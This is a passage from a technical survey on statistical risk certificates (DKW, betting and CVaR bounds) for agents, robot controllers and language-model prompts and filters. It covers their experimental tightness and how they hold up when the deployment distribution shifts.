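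Budde and colleagues fix this by looking only at planned stages, with sample sizes n, 4n, 9n and so on, and giving stage i an error probability of δ/2^i. The shrinking error probabilities widen the bound, but the sample grows fast enough that the bound still converges. For the refund agent with n = 500, the money channel's one-sided bound would be 0.737 after 500 rollouts, 0.461 after 2,000 and 0.368 after 4,500, so the tester could stop safely at the third stage. A tester who had correctly guessed the required number beforehand would have needed only 1,460 rollouts.

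The betting bound doesn't need stages, because Ville's inequality lets the tester check it after every rollout at the full δ. The tester can check the whole gate this way too, and the probability that an infeasible policy ever passes is still at most δ.

Betting can work even when the policy changes during use. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, consider a language model that a hospital or law firm keeps training on its own data. An automatic verifier marks each output as correct or failed, and the operator wants at most a share r of the released outputs to fail. The system releases an output only when the model's uncertainty score is at or below a threshold. For each of 15 thresholds, a gambler bets that the failure rate among released outputs is below r. With a stake of λ, a correct released output multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λr, a failed one multiplies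 it by 1 − λ(1 − r), and a withheld output leaves it unchanged.

The system certifies a threshold once that threshold's gambler has enough money, and it uses the highest certified threshold. The required amount depends on how δ is divided among the 15 thresholds and over successive periods. At δ = 0.05, it is about 490 units in the first period. The model can change between outputs because each bet only requires the model and the score to be fixed before the next outcome. This is the conditioning argument applied to one output at a time.

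Ville's inequality by itself covers only thresholds that are unsafe throughout a period. A threshold could be safe while the gambler is winning and become unsafe after certification, so Khosravi and Huo also assume that failure rates drift at a limited speed and that raising the threshold never lowers the failure rate. Under these assumptions, the failure rate among released outputs stays below r plus a term that shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number released. This bound holds at all times simultaneously with probability at least 1 − 2δ. It limits how often outputs fail but not how badly, so it can't replace a CVaR certificate.

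### Rollouts that share a task

The DKW proof treats F̂(x) as the proportion of successes in n independent trials. Suppose the 2,000 refund rollouts are instead 20 repeats of each of 100 requests, and the shop wants the bound to apply to new requests. Whether the agent makes a mistake may depend almost entirely on the request. In the extreme case, all 20 repeats of a request have the same cost, so the batch is 100 independent draws, each copied 20 times. With n = 100, ε is 0.122, which is larger than α = 0.1, so the bound is vacuous. A tester who overlooked the repeats and used n = 2,000 would report a bound of 0.404.

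Repeats of a request are usually only partly alike. If the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, the variance of F̂(x) is 1 + 19ρ times what it would be for independent rollouts. At ρ = 0.1, the 2,000 rollouts give about as much precision as 690 independent ones. But the tester doesn't know ρ, and a bound that relies on an estimate of it loses the finite-sample guarantee.

Shihab and colleagues measured how often the floors for all 20 candidate policies were valid together in simulated control tasks, with a target of 95%. The floors were all valid 95.7% of the time when the units were independent whole episodes. Treating consecutive chunks of episodes as if they were independent lowered this to 91.8%, and to 83.9% when the chunks were more strongly dependent.

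If the shop cares only about those 100 requests, in equal proportions, the repeats do count separately. The requests are then fixed, and the 2,000 costs are independent, although their distributions differ. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't require identical distributions, and with c = 0 it still gives 0.404.

For claims about new requests, *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) states that a guarantee on the next episode can use only one rollout per task. That is true of methods that need independent single costs, including the DKW bound, but a bound on a mean can use every rollout. The tester averages the 20 costs for each request, which gives 100 independent numbers between 0 and 1, and bounds their mean. With c = 0 and a stake of 1 fixed in advance, the betting bound on the money channel is between 0.434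 and 0.460, depending on how similar the repeats are. This is much better than a vacuous bound, but one rollout on each of 2,000 different requests would have given 0.172.

Repeats are more useful for claims about average performance within a single task. A robot that moves to a new warehouse will work there for months, so its owner may want to know how likely it is to perform well on average in that warehouse. An average over all warehouses could hide a few where it nearly always fails. Schnitzer and colleagues give a two-level guarantee for this situation. In terms of costs, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ, a new task will have a mean cost of at most B with probability at least 1 − η.

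The tester first computes an upper bound on the mean cost in each of T sampled tasks, with an error probability of β per task, and counts the k tasks whose bound is above B. If the true means were known, a binomial bound on k failures out of T would complete the calculation. Because some of the T − k passing bounds may be wrong, the theorem requires only that at least v of them are right, and solves for η in

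Pr[ Bin(T, η) ≤ T − v ] = δ/(T + 1) − Pr[ Bin(T − k, 1 − β) < v ],

where Bin(N, p) is the number of successes in N independent trials with success probability p. Dividing δ by T + 1 lets the tester try every v and keep the best result. If all 100 tasks pass, with δ = 0.05 and β = 0.0001, the best choice is v = 99, and a new task meets B with probability at least 90.3%.

A shorter argument gives a stronger result when B is fixed in advance and every task gets the same number of rollouts. A task passes if its bound is at most B. The outcomes are then independent across tasks, so the Clopper–Pearson bound applies directly to the pass rate. If all 100 tasks pass, a new task would pass with probability at least 97.0%. A task whose true mean is above B passes with probability at most β, so if S is the share of tasks whose true mean is at most B, S + (1 − S)β is at least 0.970. S is therefore at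 least 97.0% at β = 0.0001, and still at least 96.9% at β = 0.05.

Being able to use a large β helps when each task has few rollouts. Suppose a rollout scores 1 if it fails and 0 otherwise, and none of the 2,000 rollouts fails. With 20 rollouts per task, the upper bound on a task's failure rate is 13.9% at β = 0.05 and 36.9% at β = 0.0001. Using β = 0.05, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 13.9% on at least 96.9% of tasks. Tripling the number of tasks would raise the 96.9% to 99.0%, and tripling the rollouts per task would lower the 13.9% to 4.9%.

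## How tight and how reliable have such bounds been in experiments?

When researchers checked these bounds against a known risk, the bounds failed no more often than their error probability allowed. With 100 rollouts, bounds on quantiles and failure rates were close to the true values, but bounds on the mean and on CVaR were loose. In one large study of trained policies, bounds on the mean cost became useful at 2,000 episodes per policy.

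A bound's reliability is measured by its coverage, the share of batches in which it is at least as high as the true risk. Testers compute the bound on many fresh batches of rollouts and estimate the true risk from a much larger sample. The theorems already guarantee coverage for independent rollouts, so these tests mainly catch mistakes in the code or the proof. They are more useful for measuring how far the bounds sit above the true risk.

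### Simulated robots

Vincent and colleagues tested their bounds on three simulated robots called Half Cheetah, Ant and Swimmer. Each policy was a fixed sequence of 20 motor commands, which an optimiser had tuned to move the robot forward while using little effort. The simulated physics had no randomness, so rollouts differed only because of small random changes to the starting state. For each policy, they computed 1,000 bounds, each from 100 fresh rollouts, with δ = 0.2, and estimated the true value from 10,000 rollouts. The quantile and CVaR tests concerned the worst 30% of outcomes.

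Vincent and colleagues tested bounds that were allowed to fall below the true value up to 20% of the time. In every test, at least 80% of the bounds were high enough. Some fell below the true value for the quantile (on Half Cheetah) and the failure rate (on Ant), but none did for the mean (on Ant) or CVaR (on Swimmer). Bounds that almost never fail despite this 20% allowance are higher than they need to be.

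The DKW gap explains most of this. With 100 rollouts and δ = 0.2, the gap is 0.09, so the mean and CVaR bounds in effect assign the largest possible cost to about nine rollouts. Those nine make up almost a third of the 30 rollouts in the worst 30%. The quantile bound does not depend on the largest possible cost. It is the 75th smallest of the 100 costs, while the sample quantile is the 70th. For continuous costs, the quantile bound fails about 16% of the time.

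Vincent and colleagues describe the mean and CVaR bounds as "somewhat loose" at this sample size, and they used quantiles and failure rates in their later experiments. Their bounds were still tighter than those from three earlier papers on the same robots. The experiment is good evidence that the CVaR bound is valid, but it gives little reason to expect a useful bound from 100 rollouts. It also covers only one policy for each measure, at a higher error probability than most testers would want for a safety decision.

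Vincent and colleagues also measured how often a gate accepts bad policies. An Ant rollout failed if the robot's torso height left a set range, and the limit on the failure probability was 30%. They generated 20 policies from random motor commands and estimated each policy's true failure rate from 1,000 rollouts. They applied the gate to each policy 1,000 times, using ten new rollouts each time. Every policy over the limit passed in less than 20% of trials, as the guarantee requires.

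With ten rollouts, the gate is safe but often rejects feasible policies. At δ = 0.2, it accepts a policy only if at most one of the ten rollouts fails. A policy at the 30% limit passes 15% of the time, and a feasible policy with a true failure rate of 20% passes only 38% of the time. With 100 rollouts, the gate allows 25 failures, and the policy with the 20% failure rate passes 91% of the time. The experiment had a single constraint and did not include a CVaR limit. Vincent and colleagues had no simple formula to predict the acceptance rate under a CVaR limit.

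### Trained policies with a cost budget

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, trained policies to imitate recorded episodes that a filter had picked out as safe. They trained five policies, with different random seeds, for each of 15 simulated locomotion and navigation tasks. They call a policy safe if its mean cost per episode is within a budget of 20 or 25, depending on the task. The mean is hard to bound because the cost of an episode can be as high as 1,000.

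Their first evaluation ran each policy for 100 episodes, which was too few. With costs of up to 1,000, the last term of the empirical Bernstein bound is

1,000 × 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

At δ = 0.1 and n = 100, this term is 71, almost three times the larger budget, even if every episode has zero cost. With 2,000 episodes it is 3.5. Haroon and Fleming therefore ran each finished policy for 2,000 fresh episodes. They set the maximum cost at 1,000 in advance rather than using the largest cost they observed.

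On 10 of the 15 tasks, the bounds for all five policies were within the budget. The table shows some of the results. Its last column gives an exact binomial upper limit on the share of episodes that exceed the budget. Haroon and Fleming computed this limit from the original 100 episodes per policy.

| Task | Mean cost over five policies | Highest of the five bounds | Budget | Limit on share of episodes over budget |
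|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.5 | 5.8 | 20 | 0.5% |
| Hopper | 3.9 | 13.1 | 20 | 4.5% |
| PointGoal2 | 18.5 | 24.0 | 25 | 31.8% |
| CarButton2 | 18.4 | 26.1 | 25 | 24.8% |
| PointCircle1 | 21.0 | 65.8 | 25 | 28.9% |
| Swimmer | 59.7 | 221.3 | 20 | 42.7% |

CarButton2 and PointCircle1 both had an average cost within the budget but failed certification, for different reasons. On CarButton2, all five policies had sample means within the budget, but the highest bound exceeded it by 1.1. A tighter method such as the betting bound might well have certified them. On PointCircle1, the average hid two bad policies with mean costs of 59.1 and 27.6, while the other three were between 4.7 and 7.3. Statistics about the training data would hardly have identified the two bad policies in advance, since each statistic that Haroon and Fleming checked explained only about a tenth of the variation in cost.

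The choice of bound mattered here because Hoeffding's inequality would have added 24 to each sample mean, more than the smaller budget and nearly all of the larger one. Even the empirical Bernstein method could not have certified a limit of 25 on CVaR at α = 0.1. Its term of 3.5 becomes 35 when divided by α, so the policy would have failed even with zero cost in all 2,000 episodes.

The last column of the table shows that a policy can meet a budget on average while many of its episodes exceed it. The PointGoal2 policies were all certified, yet roughly 29% of their episodes went over budget. Across all 15 tasks, the upper limit on the share of episodes over budget was 22.4%, compared with 62.7% for policies that imitated all the recorded data and 24.3% for policies trained only on episodes known to be within budget. These pooled figures apply to a policy picked at random from the study and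 don't bound the failure rate of any particular policy. They also include the three tasks that were unsafe on average.

Each mean-cost bound has its own 10% error probability. Certifying all five policies on a task needs no correction, for the same reason that a gate needs none for several channels, so the expected number of wrongly certified tasks out of 15 is at most 1.5. Haroon and Fleming did not repeat the 2,000-episode evaluation to measure coverage. The same 12 tasks were safe on average in this evaluation and in the earlier 100-episode one, so the earlier estimates were right, but they could not have supported a guarantee.

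### Wrong certificates among those issued

Haroon and Fleming's main certificate uses safety labels for 200 recorded episodes to bound the share of unsafe episodes among those selected for training at 25%. To test its reliability, they drew 2,000 new sets of labelled episodes for each combination of task, seed and sample size. At most 7.8% of draws led to a wrong certificate, below the 10% allowed.

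That percentage counts all draws, including those that produced no certificate. Someone who holds a certificate may care more about how often issued certificates are wrong. On the PointGoal1 task, 65% of draws led to a certificate and 7% of those certificates were wrong. On Ant, only 0.4% of draws did, and every one of those certificates was wrong. The general relationship is

Pr[wrong | certified] ≤ δ/Pr[certified].

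For PointGoal1 the right-hand side is 0.1/0.65, or about 15%. It gives no protection when fewer than 10% of draws lead to a certificate, because it then exceeds 1. The same problem can affect a gate for policies. If a team submits many policies, most of them infeasible, each infeasible policy has at most a 5% chance of passing at δ = 0.05, but a large share of the policies that pass may be infeasible.

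A certificate for the data also doesn't apply to the policy trained on it. On Swimmer, only 14.5% of the episodes selected for one policy were unsafe, well under 25%, but the policies trained for this task had an average cost of about 59, against a budget of 20.

### A guarantee for a population of policies

Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, built a system that decides whether a trained controller may run an industrial plant. The system approves the controller, rejects it or abstains. If it abstains, a conventional controller takes over. They tested the system on simulations of papermaking and of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard benchmark based on a chemical plant.

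The system gives a controller a risk score in each operating scenario. The score combines the rate of limit violations, the CVaR of the worst 5% of outcomes and the recovery time, weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A score above 0.2 counts as a failure, and a controller is unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of scenarios. The system doesn't bound CVaR separately.

Averaged over the two plants, 4.4% of the controllers that the system approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best of 14 baselines. The system approved or rejected 88.6% of controllers and abstained on the rest, while that baseline decided only 79.8% of cases. (Jang and colleagues call this share coverage, which is a different use of the word.) When they adjusted each method to decide 85% of cases, 4.8% of the controllers approved by their system were unsafe, compared with 7.2% for the next best method.

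For a new controller, the system uses about 152 simulated runs to search for conditions where the controller starts to fail. A neural network converts the results into a predicted risk between 0 and 1. Because the prediction may be wrong, the system also uses 500 calibration controllers whose safety is known from separate simulations. Each safe one gets an error score of 0, and each unsafe one gets 1 minus its predicted risk. The system adds the 451st smallest of these scores to the new controller's predicted risk, and approves the controller if the sum is at most 0.05.

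An unsafe controller that got approved would have an error score of at least 0.95, which is more than the amount added. If the 500 calibration controllers and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new one's error score is above the 451st smallest with probability at most 50/501, just under 10%. This gives

Pr[controller is unsafe and approved] ≤ 0.10.

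The probability here is over the draw of both the controller and the calibration data. Independent runs of the same training process are exchangeable, but the guarantee doesn't apply to a controller that engineers choose because it looked best, since that choice makes it no longer exchangeable with the others.

A gate based on risk certificates makes a stronger promise. It accepts each infeasible policy with probability at most δ, whichever policy that is. Averaging over any population of policies then gives

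Pr[policy is infeasible and accepted] ≤ δ × Pr[policy is infeasible].

A guarantee over a population of controllers does not imply a guarantee for each controller. Suppose 8% of controllers in the population are unsafe. A rule that approves everything meets the 10% guarantee, even though it approves every unsafe controller. With δ = 0.05, a per-policy gate would approve an unsafe controller in at most 0.05 × 8% = 0.4% of cases from the same population.

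Jang and colleagues' calibration step depends on the population in another way. If 50 or more of the 500 calibration controllers are unsafe but have a predicted risk below 0.95, the amount added exceeds 0.05 and the system can't approve any new controller, however safe it is.

A per-policy test would also take fairly few runs in this setting. With 152 runs in scenarios drawn from the intended operating conditions, an exact binomial test at δ = 0.1 allows three failures when the limit is 5%. A controller that fails 1% of the time passes this test 93% of the time, and one that fails 2% of the time passes 64% of the time. The test needs no calibration controllers, whereas labelling 500 of them with 500 scenarios each takes 250,000 runs. None of the 14 baselines is a test of this kind, so the experiment doesn't show whether the population-level method is better. The population-level method would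 probably have the largest advantage for controllers just under the 5% limit, many of which the binomial test rejects.

### Choosing instructions for a language model

A language model with fixed instructions is a policy, so changing the instructions gives a new candidate to certify. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) computes an upper bound on the risk of each candidate set of instructions and keeps the sets whose bounds are within a limit. The user can then pick the most helpful of these.

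The paper's simplest experiment bounded the mean error rate of CodeLlama-7b on MBPP, a set of programming problems. A problem counted as an error if none of ten attempts passed all its unit tests. Each of 100 trials used 500 randomly drawn problems, with δ = 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.055 to the sample error rate at this size. The sharper Hoeffding–Bentkus bound was closer to the error rate on held-out problems. This is the paper's best evidence of tightness, but it only covers bounds on a mean.

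In the second experiment, Zollo and colleagues compared 20 sets of instructions for Flan-T5-XXL on 3,500 queries from Anthropic's Helpfulness and Harmlessness dataset. An automatic classifier scored the toxicity of each reply. To control the tail, they required the 92.5% quantile of toxicity to be at most 0.05, with 95% confidence. The set with the highest helpfulness score violated this limit on held-out queries, while the best certified set met it. This quantile limit is weaker than a CVaR limit of 0.05 on the worst 7.5% of replies.

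In a third experiment, Falcon-40B summarised patients' medical questions from the MeQSum dataset. The aim was to use 500 questions to keep the Gini coefficient, which measures how unequally errors are spread over patients, at or below 0.33. Instructions that met the limit gave more even results but lower average quality than the best-scoring ones. Both of these experiments show how a certificate can change which instructions a user picks. Each covers a single selection, so neither measures how often the guarantee would fail.

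### Limiting the CVaR of toxicity

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) limits CVaR directly. Its method filters a model's replies by a machine toxicity score and uses human ratings to set the filter's strictness. The loss for a prompt is the highest human rating among the replies that pass, so loosening the filter cannot lower the loss.

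Because of this property, the method can try many thresholds without a correction. It starts with the strictest filter and loosens it for as long as the upper bound on CVaR stays within the target. It chooses too loose a filter only if the bound fails at the first threshold where the true risk exceeds the target. That threshold does not depend on the data, so only the bound there has to hold.

Chen and colleagues tested three bounds on replies by Llama 2 7B to 10,000 prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset. They used 6,000 prompts to set the filter and 4,000 to measure the result, with δ = 0.05. The targets for the average over the worst half, quarter or tenth of prompts ranged from 0.15 to 0.35. An existing toxicity classifier stood in for the human raters.

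All three bounds kept the average measured CVaR within the target. The DKW bound was the most conservative, and Berk–Jones was somewhat less so. The third, a large-sample bound based on the normal distribution, came closest to the target and rejected the fewest replies. Its advantage grew as the tail became smaller. For the worst tenth, the paper's DKW formula gives a bound of 0.175 even when every loss is zero, so no filter could meet the strictest target of 0.15 under that bound.

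The paper's introduction describes its guarantees as finite-sample, but the theorem for the large-sample bound holds only as the number of prompts approaches infinity. The DKW and Berk–Jones versions do have finite-sample guarantees. Relying on the limit may matter little with 6,000 prompts, but it probably contributed to the large-sample method's shortfall in Shi and colleagues' photograph experiment, which used only 200 images for tuning.

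The toxicity experiment can't show how reliable the bounds are. Chen and colleagues repeated it 15 times for the DKW and large-sample bounds and three times for Berk–Jones, which is slow to compute. They report the average result and its standard error, not how many repetitions exceeded the target. Even if none of 15 independent repetitions had failed, that would rule out only failure rates above 18% at 95% confidence.

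The same group's follow-up, *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026), handles data that change over time. Its method keeps adjusting the system during use so that the CVaR of the losses so far approaches a target, even if an adversary chooses the data. The paper applies the method to investment portfolios and toxic replies. The guarantee covers the losses of a system that keeps changing, so it can't certify a fixed policy before deployment.

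### How often language-model outputs can be certified

Many configurations can't be certified at a reasonable risk limit. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) compares three bounds on mean risk across 716 configurations. At a target risk of 0.30, the best bound certified 16% of configurations for recognising names in text, 11% for classification, 8% for question answering and nearly all for producing structured JSON. Raising the target to 0.40 increased the first three figures to 28%, 19% and 13%. Some of the failures may reflect loose bounds, but in others the true risk is surely above the target.

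No single bound was always best. Hoeffding's inequality certified three configurations that the other two bounds missed. The e-CRC method, which uses the same kind of evidence as the betting bound, certified ten that the others missed, as well as every configuration that the empirical Bernstein bound certified. Hoeffding's inequality did better than empirical Bernstein at relaxed targets, where the newly certifiable configurations had high variance. When variance is high, estimating it does little to tighten the Bernstein bound, and the bound's last term still loosens it.

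### Several risks at once

The robot, plant and toxicity experiments above each bounded one quantity. More recent work on language models bounds several at once, usually with a union bound. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) measures how much is lost by doing so. The model answers only the questions it is confident about, and the method limits its risk on five overlapping groups of questions from the ARC benchmark. One group contains all the questions, one covers a single subject area, and the other three cover different levels of difficulty.

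Neither the corrected nor the uncorrected version exceeded its risk limit in any of 500 trials. The correction reduced the share of questions answered from 58.4% to 47.8%, and it was unnecessary on this dataset because the uncorrected bounds were already conservative. Without it, however, the chance of at least one violation could in theory be five times as high, and another dataset could come closer to that.

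The correction reduced power more when Haroon and Fleming used it to choose among 12 filter settings. On PointGoal1, testing the settings in a fixed order at the full δ produced a certificate in 65% of draws, compared with only about 30% for both the union bound and Holm's procedure. All three methods kept the rate of wrong certificates below the allowed 10%. The labelled sample contained only 200 episodes, so each test had limited power.

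The exact form of the correction matters less. *Certified Domain Consistency for Multi-Domain Retrieval* (2026) combines 3C + 1 statements for C subject areas. On one dataset, the certified value was 0.709 with the union bound and 0.693 with Šidák's correction. *RubricWorld* (2026) also divides δ equally when it certifies a change to a language model's grading rubric. One statement covers the errors that the change should fix, and the others cover harm at each grade boundary. *MultiRisk* (2025) sets score thresholds one after another to control several risks.

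The table separates how well each guarantee held from how useful the result was.

| Study and quantity | What the guarantee covers | Evidence that it held | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent and colleagues, quantile and failure rate | One fixed policy, n = 100 | Held in at least 80% of 1,000 repetitions, as required | Close to the true value |
| Vincent and colleagues, mean and CVaR | One fixed policy, n = 100 | Held, with no reported failures | Loose |
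| Haroon and Fleming, mean cost | One fixed policy, n = 2,000 | Theorem only, no repeated test | Certified all policies on 10 of 15 tasks |
| Haroon and Fleming, unsafe training data | One set of recorded episodes, 200 labels | Wrong in at most 7.8% of draws, 10% allowed | Certified 4 of 15 tasks |
| Jang and colleagues, unsafe approvals | Average over a population of policies | 4.4% of approved controllers unsafe | Decided 88.6% of cases |
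| Zollo and colleagues, mean coding error | One fixed set of instructions, n = 500 | 100 trials, no failure rate given | Close with the sharper bound |
| Chen and colleagues, CVaR, large-sample bound | A tuned filter, as n approaches infinity | Average within target over 15 repetitions | Closest to the target |
| Chen and colleagues, CVaR, DKW and Berk–Jones | A tuned filter, n = 6,000 | Average within target over 15 and 3 repetitions | Looser, especially for small tails |
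| *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, risk in five groups | All five groups together | No violations in 500 trials | Answered 47.8% of questions, or 58.4% uncorrected |

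## How far can deployment differ from the test before the bound fails?

How far deployment can differ from the test depends heavily on which bound the tester uses. Suppose one request in 200 causes no error in the test but the worst possible error after release. Allowing for this raises the DKW bound on the money channel from 0.404 to 0.454, just over the limit. The betting bound starts at 0.171, so it can allow for about one such request in 36 before reaching the limit.

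All the bounds so far assume that deployment episodes have the same cost distribution as the held-out rollouts. Vincent and colleagues, who draw their rollouts from a simulator, state a stronger assumption, that the simulator exactly reproduces the dynamics the robot will encounter. They acknowledge that this never holds. Their proofs don't require it, because they use only the costs. A simulator with the wrong friction can still give a valid bound if it produces the same cost distribution as deployment.

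### Limiting the gap between the two cost distributions

Let F be the cumulative distribution of a channel's cost in the test, and let G be the one in deployment. The one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is

κ = the largest value of F(x) − G(x) over all costs x.

κ is the largest amount, over all cost levels, by which the share of episodes above that level is higher in deployment than in the test. If the share is no higher in deployment at any level, κ is zero. If a share s of deployment requests is of a new kind and the rest match the test, κ is at most s, whatever the new requests cost.

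Suppose the tester knows an upper limit on κ. With probability at least 1 − δ, F(x) is at least F̂(x) − ε at every x, and G(x) is never below F(x) − κ. Together these give

G(x) ≥ F̂(x) − (ε + κ) for every x.

Vincent and colleagues therefore lower the observed curve by ε + κ instead of ε and calculate the CVaR as before. The error probability stays at δ because κ is fixed rather than estimated. Costs in deployment must also stay within the maximum used in the bound. With κ = 0.01, the money channel's bound is (0.0274 + 0.01 + 0.013)/0.1 = 0.504.

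The increase is never more than κ/α, and here it is exactly that. Pariente and Indelman give the worst case without any sampling error. For costs between 0 and 1 and κ below α,

CVaR_α in deployment ≤ κ/α + (1 − κ/α) × CVaR_(α − κ) in the test.

Episodes with the maximum cost make up a share κ/α of the tail, and the worst test episodes make up the rest. If κ ≥ α, the bound is vacuous.

More rollouts shrink ε but not κ. With κ = 0.01, the money channel needs about 3,100 rollouts to meet the limit of 0.45, compared with 1,460 when κ is zero. Once κ reaches 0.032, no number of rollouts is enough.

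Bounds on other quantities are less sensitive to κ, because only the CVaR bound multiplies it by 1/α, as it does ε. For a failure rate, the tester adds κ to the bound, so the money channel's Clopper–Pearson bound rises from 5.9% to 6.9%. For the 0.9 quantile, the tester bounds the 0.91 quantile of the test costs instead.

Pariente and Indelman also let the gap vary with the cost level, so a tester who knows more about the shift can use a smaller allowance for severe costs. Suppose the share of requests that cost anything could rise by 0.01, but the share costing more than 0.2 could rise by only 0.002. The money channel's bound is then 0.440 instead of 0.504, and the agent passes.

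All of this assumes that costs have a maximum. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, study costs that have no maximum but have a known limit on some moment. They measure the shift by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. With a known limit on the mean square, the possible change in CVaR is proportional to the square root of the shift, so making the change ten times smaller requires a shift a hundred times smaller. They also prove that no better exponent is possible.

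### Ignoring the shift

If the tester reports the ordinary DKW bound although the distributions differ by κ, the bound still holds whenever F̂ exceeds F by no more than ε − κ. By the DKW inequality, its error probability is at most

exp(−2n(ε − κ)²), for κ below ε.

With 2,000 rollouts and κ = 0.01, this is 0.30, so the guaranteed confidence falls from 95% to 70%. (Vincent and colleagues restrict κ further because their version of the DKW inequality covers only error probabilities up to 0.5.)

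A larger batch makes this worse. With 8,000 rollouts, ε is only 0.0137, and the guaranteed confidence at κ = 0.01 is about 20%. The extra data bring the bound closer to the risk in the test, which can differ from the risk in deployment.

The actual failure rate can be much lower than this formula allows. If the money channel's true test distribution matches the observed proportions, its CVaR is 0.13 in the test and at most 0.23 in a deployment with κ = 0.01. The DKW bound of 0.404 would almost certainly still cover a CVaR of 0.23 because it is so loose, but the betting bound of 0.171 almost certainly would not.

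Vincent and colleagues describe this as an inherent trade-off between precision and robustness, but they advise against choosing a loose bound for protection. It is better to start with a tight bound and add an explicit allowance. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost with Performance Guarantees* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) proves that CVaR changes by at most κ/α when costs lie between 0 and 1 and the two distributions differ by at most κ in either direction. An upper bound needs only the one-sided κ, so the tester can add κ/α to any valid certificate. At κ = 0.01, the betting bound becomes 0.271, still far below the unadjusted DKW bound.

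Vincent and colleagues tested their formulas by changing the random noise in a simulated robot's starting state. For Half Cheetah, they computed 1,000 bounds on a cost quantile at one noise level and compared them with the true quantile at other levels, estimated from 10,000 runs at each. The bounds always held at least as often as the formula guaranteed. When the true noise was lower than assumed, they held more often than at the original level, even though κ was positive and the guaranteed confidence had fallen. This is probably because κ also counts changes among low costs, which don't affect a high quantile.

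The Ant experiment used failure-rate bounds with allowances of 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15. Whenever the true increase in the failure rate was within the allowance, the bound held with at least the promised confidence. Both experiments confirm the theory for a shift that the experimenters controlled. Neither tested the CVaR bound or showed how large κ is for a real robot.

### Familiar episodes in a different mix

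Deployment can also change how often each kind of episode occurs without introducing new kinds. For example, complaints about damaged goods might become twice as common after a sale. A CVaR certificate already covers some of these changes, because CVaR is the largest mean cost over all distributions that make no outcome more than 1/α times as likely as in the test. Mhammedi and colleagues' bound is based on this weighted-average form of CVaR, which Pariente and Indelman's 2025 paper traces to Artzner and colleagues (1999).

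To prove it, give each outcome a weight w, its probability in deployment divided by its probability in the test. The weights lie between 0 and 1/α, they average 1 over the test distribution, and the mean cost in deployment is E[wX]. For any c,

E[wX] = c + E[w(X − c)] ≤ c + E[(X − c)+]/α.

The equality holds because the weights average 1. The inequality holds because no weight is above 1/α and replacing negative values of X − c with zero can't lower the average. The CVaR is the smallest value of the right-hand side over all c, so no such distribution has a higher mean than the CVaR.

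Mhammedi and colleagues' worst weighting gives each outcome in the tail a weight of 1/α and every other outcome a weight of 0. Under this weighting, the weighted mean equals the CVaR. If c is the (1 − α) quantile, w(X − c) equals (X − c)+/α for every outcome, so the inequality becomes an equality.

The money channel's betting bound of 0.171 is therefore also a 95% upper bound on the mean cost in any deployment where no kind of request becomes more than ten times as common, as long as the agent handles each kind as it did in the test. It does not bound the CVaR in such a deployment. Making outcomes up to r times as likely and then averaging the worst fraction α amounts to using weights of up to r/α, so

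CVaR_α in deployment ≤ CVaR_(α/r) in the test.

A tenfold change thus requires a bound on the test CVaR at α = 0.01, where the sample value is 0.5, over the shop's limit even before any allowance for sampling error. A twofold change requires α = 0.05, where the betting bound is 0.342. The betting bound stays within the limit for r up to about 2.6, and the DKW bound only up to about 1.1.

A limit on r excludes every outcome that was impossible in the test, however rare it is in deployment, because multiplying a probability of zero by r still gives zero. If the test contained only requests in English, a single request in Spanish could produce a kind of failure that no value of r covers. A limit on κ allows for new outcomes but works poorly when existing outcomes change in frequency, since doubling the probability of some of them can make κ as large as 0.5.

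The tester can combine the two limits. Suppose at most 1% of deployment requests are of a new kind, and among the rest no familiar kind is more than twice as common as it was in the test. The betting bound is then 0.342 + 0.1 = 0.442, and the money channel still passes.

### Reweighting the rollouts

Sometimes the tester knows the new mix. Suppose damaged-goods complaints make up 20% of test requests and will make up 40% of deployment requests. Each damaged-goods rollout then gets weight 2, and every other rollout gets weight 0.75. For a c chosen in advance,

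CVaR_α in deployment ≤ c + E[w(X − c)+]/α,

where the expectation is over the test distribution. The tester only has to bound the mean of the weighted excesses, which lie between 0 and 2(1 − c).

With c = 0 and a betting stake of 0.5 on half the weighted cost, the money channel's bound depends on which requests produced the costly rollouts. If all 100 were damaged-goods complaints, the bound is 0.342. If none were, it is 0.160, slightly below the original 0.171. A tester who knows only that r is at most 2 has to report 0.342 in both cases.

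Reweighting the whole cumulative distribution requires far more data. Pariente and Indelman's 2026 paper proves a DKW-type inequality for weighted samples, in which the allowance grows in proportion to the largest weight or slightly faster. With 2,000 rollouts, a largest weight of 2 and δ = 0.05, the allowance is about 0.33, more than three times the tail fraction. Reducing it below 0.1 requires about 26,000 rollouts. The inequality covers errors in both directions and weights rescaled to sum to 1, which are needed for the paper's planning application but not for a certificate.

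### Small changes in every episode

Suppose every refund request costs 0.001 more in deployment than in the test, perhaps because of a new processing fee. The CVaR rises by only 0.001. But 95% of the test requests cost nothing, while every deployment request costs something, so κ is at least 0.95 and any bound based on it is vacuous.

The Wasserstein distance suits this kind of change better. It is the smallest average amount by which costs must move to turn one distribution into the other, or equivalently the area between their cumulative curves. If the distance is W, then

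CVaR_α in deployment ≤ CVaR_α in the test + W/α.

This follows from writing CVaR as a minimum over c. Changing a cost changes its excess over c by no more than the same amount, so the average excess changes by at most W. The formula divides that average by α, so CVaR changes by at most W/α. For the processing fee, the bound rises by 0.01, which is still ten times the true change because the bound allows for the whole increase falling on the worst tenth of episodes.

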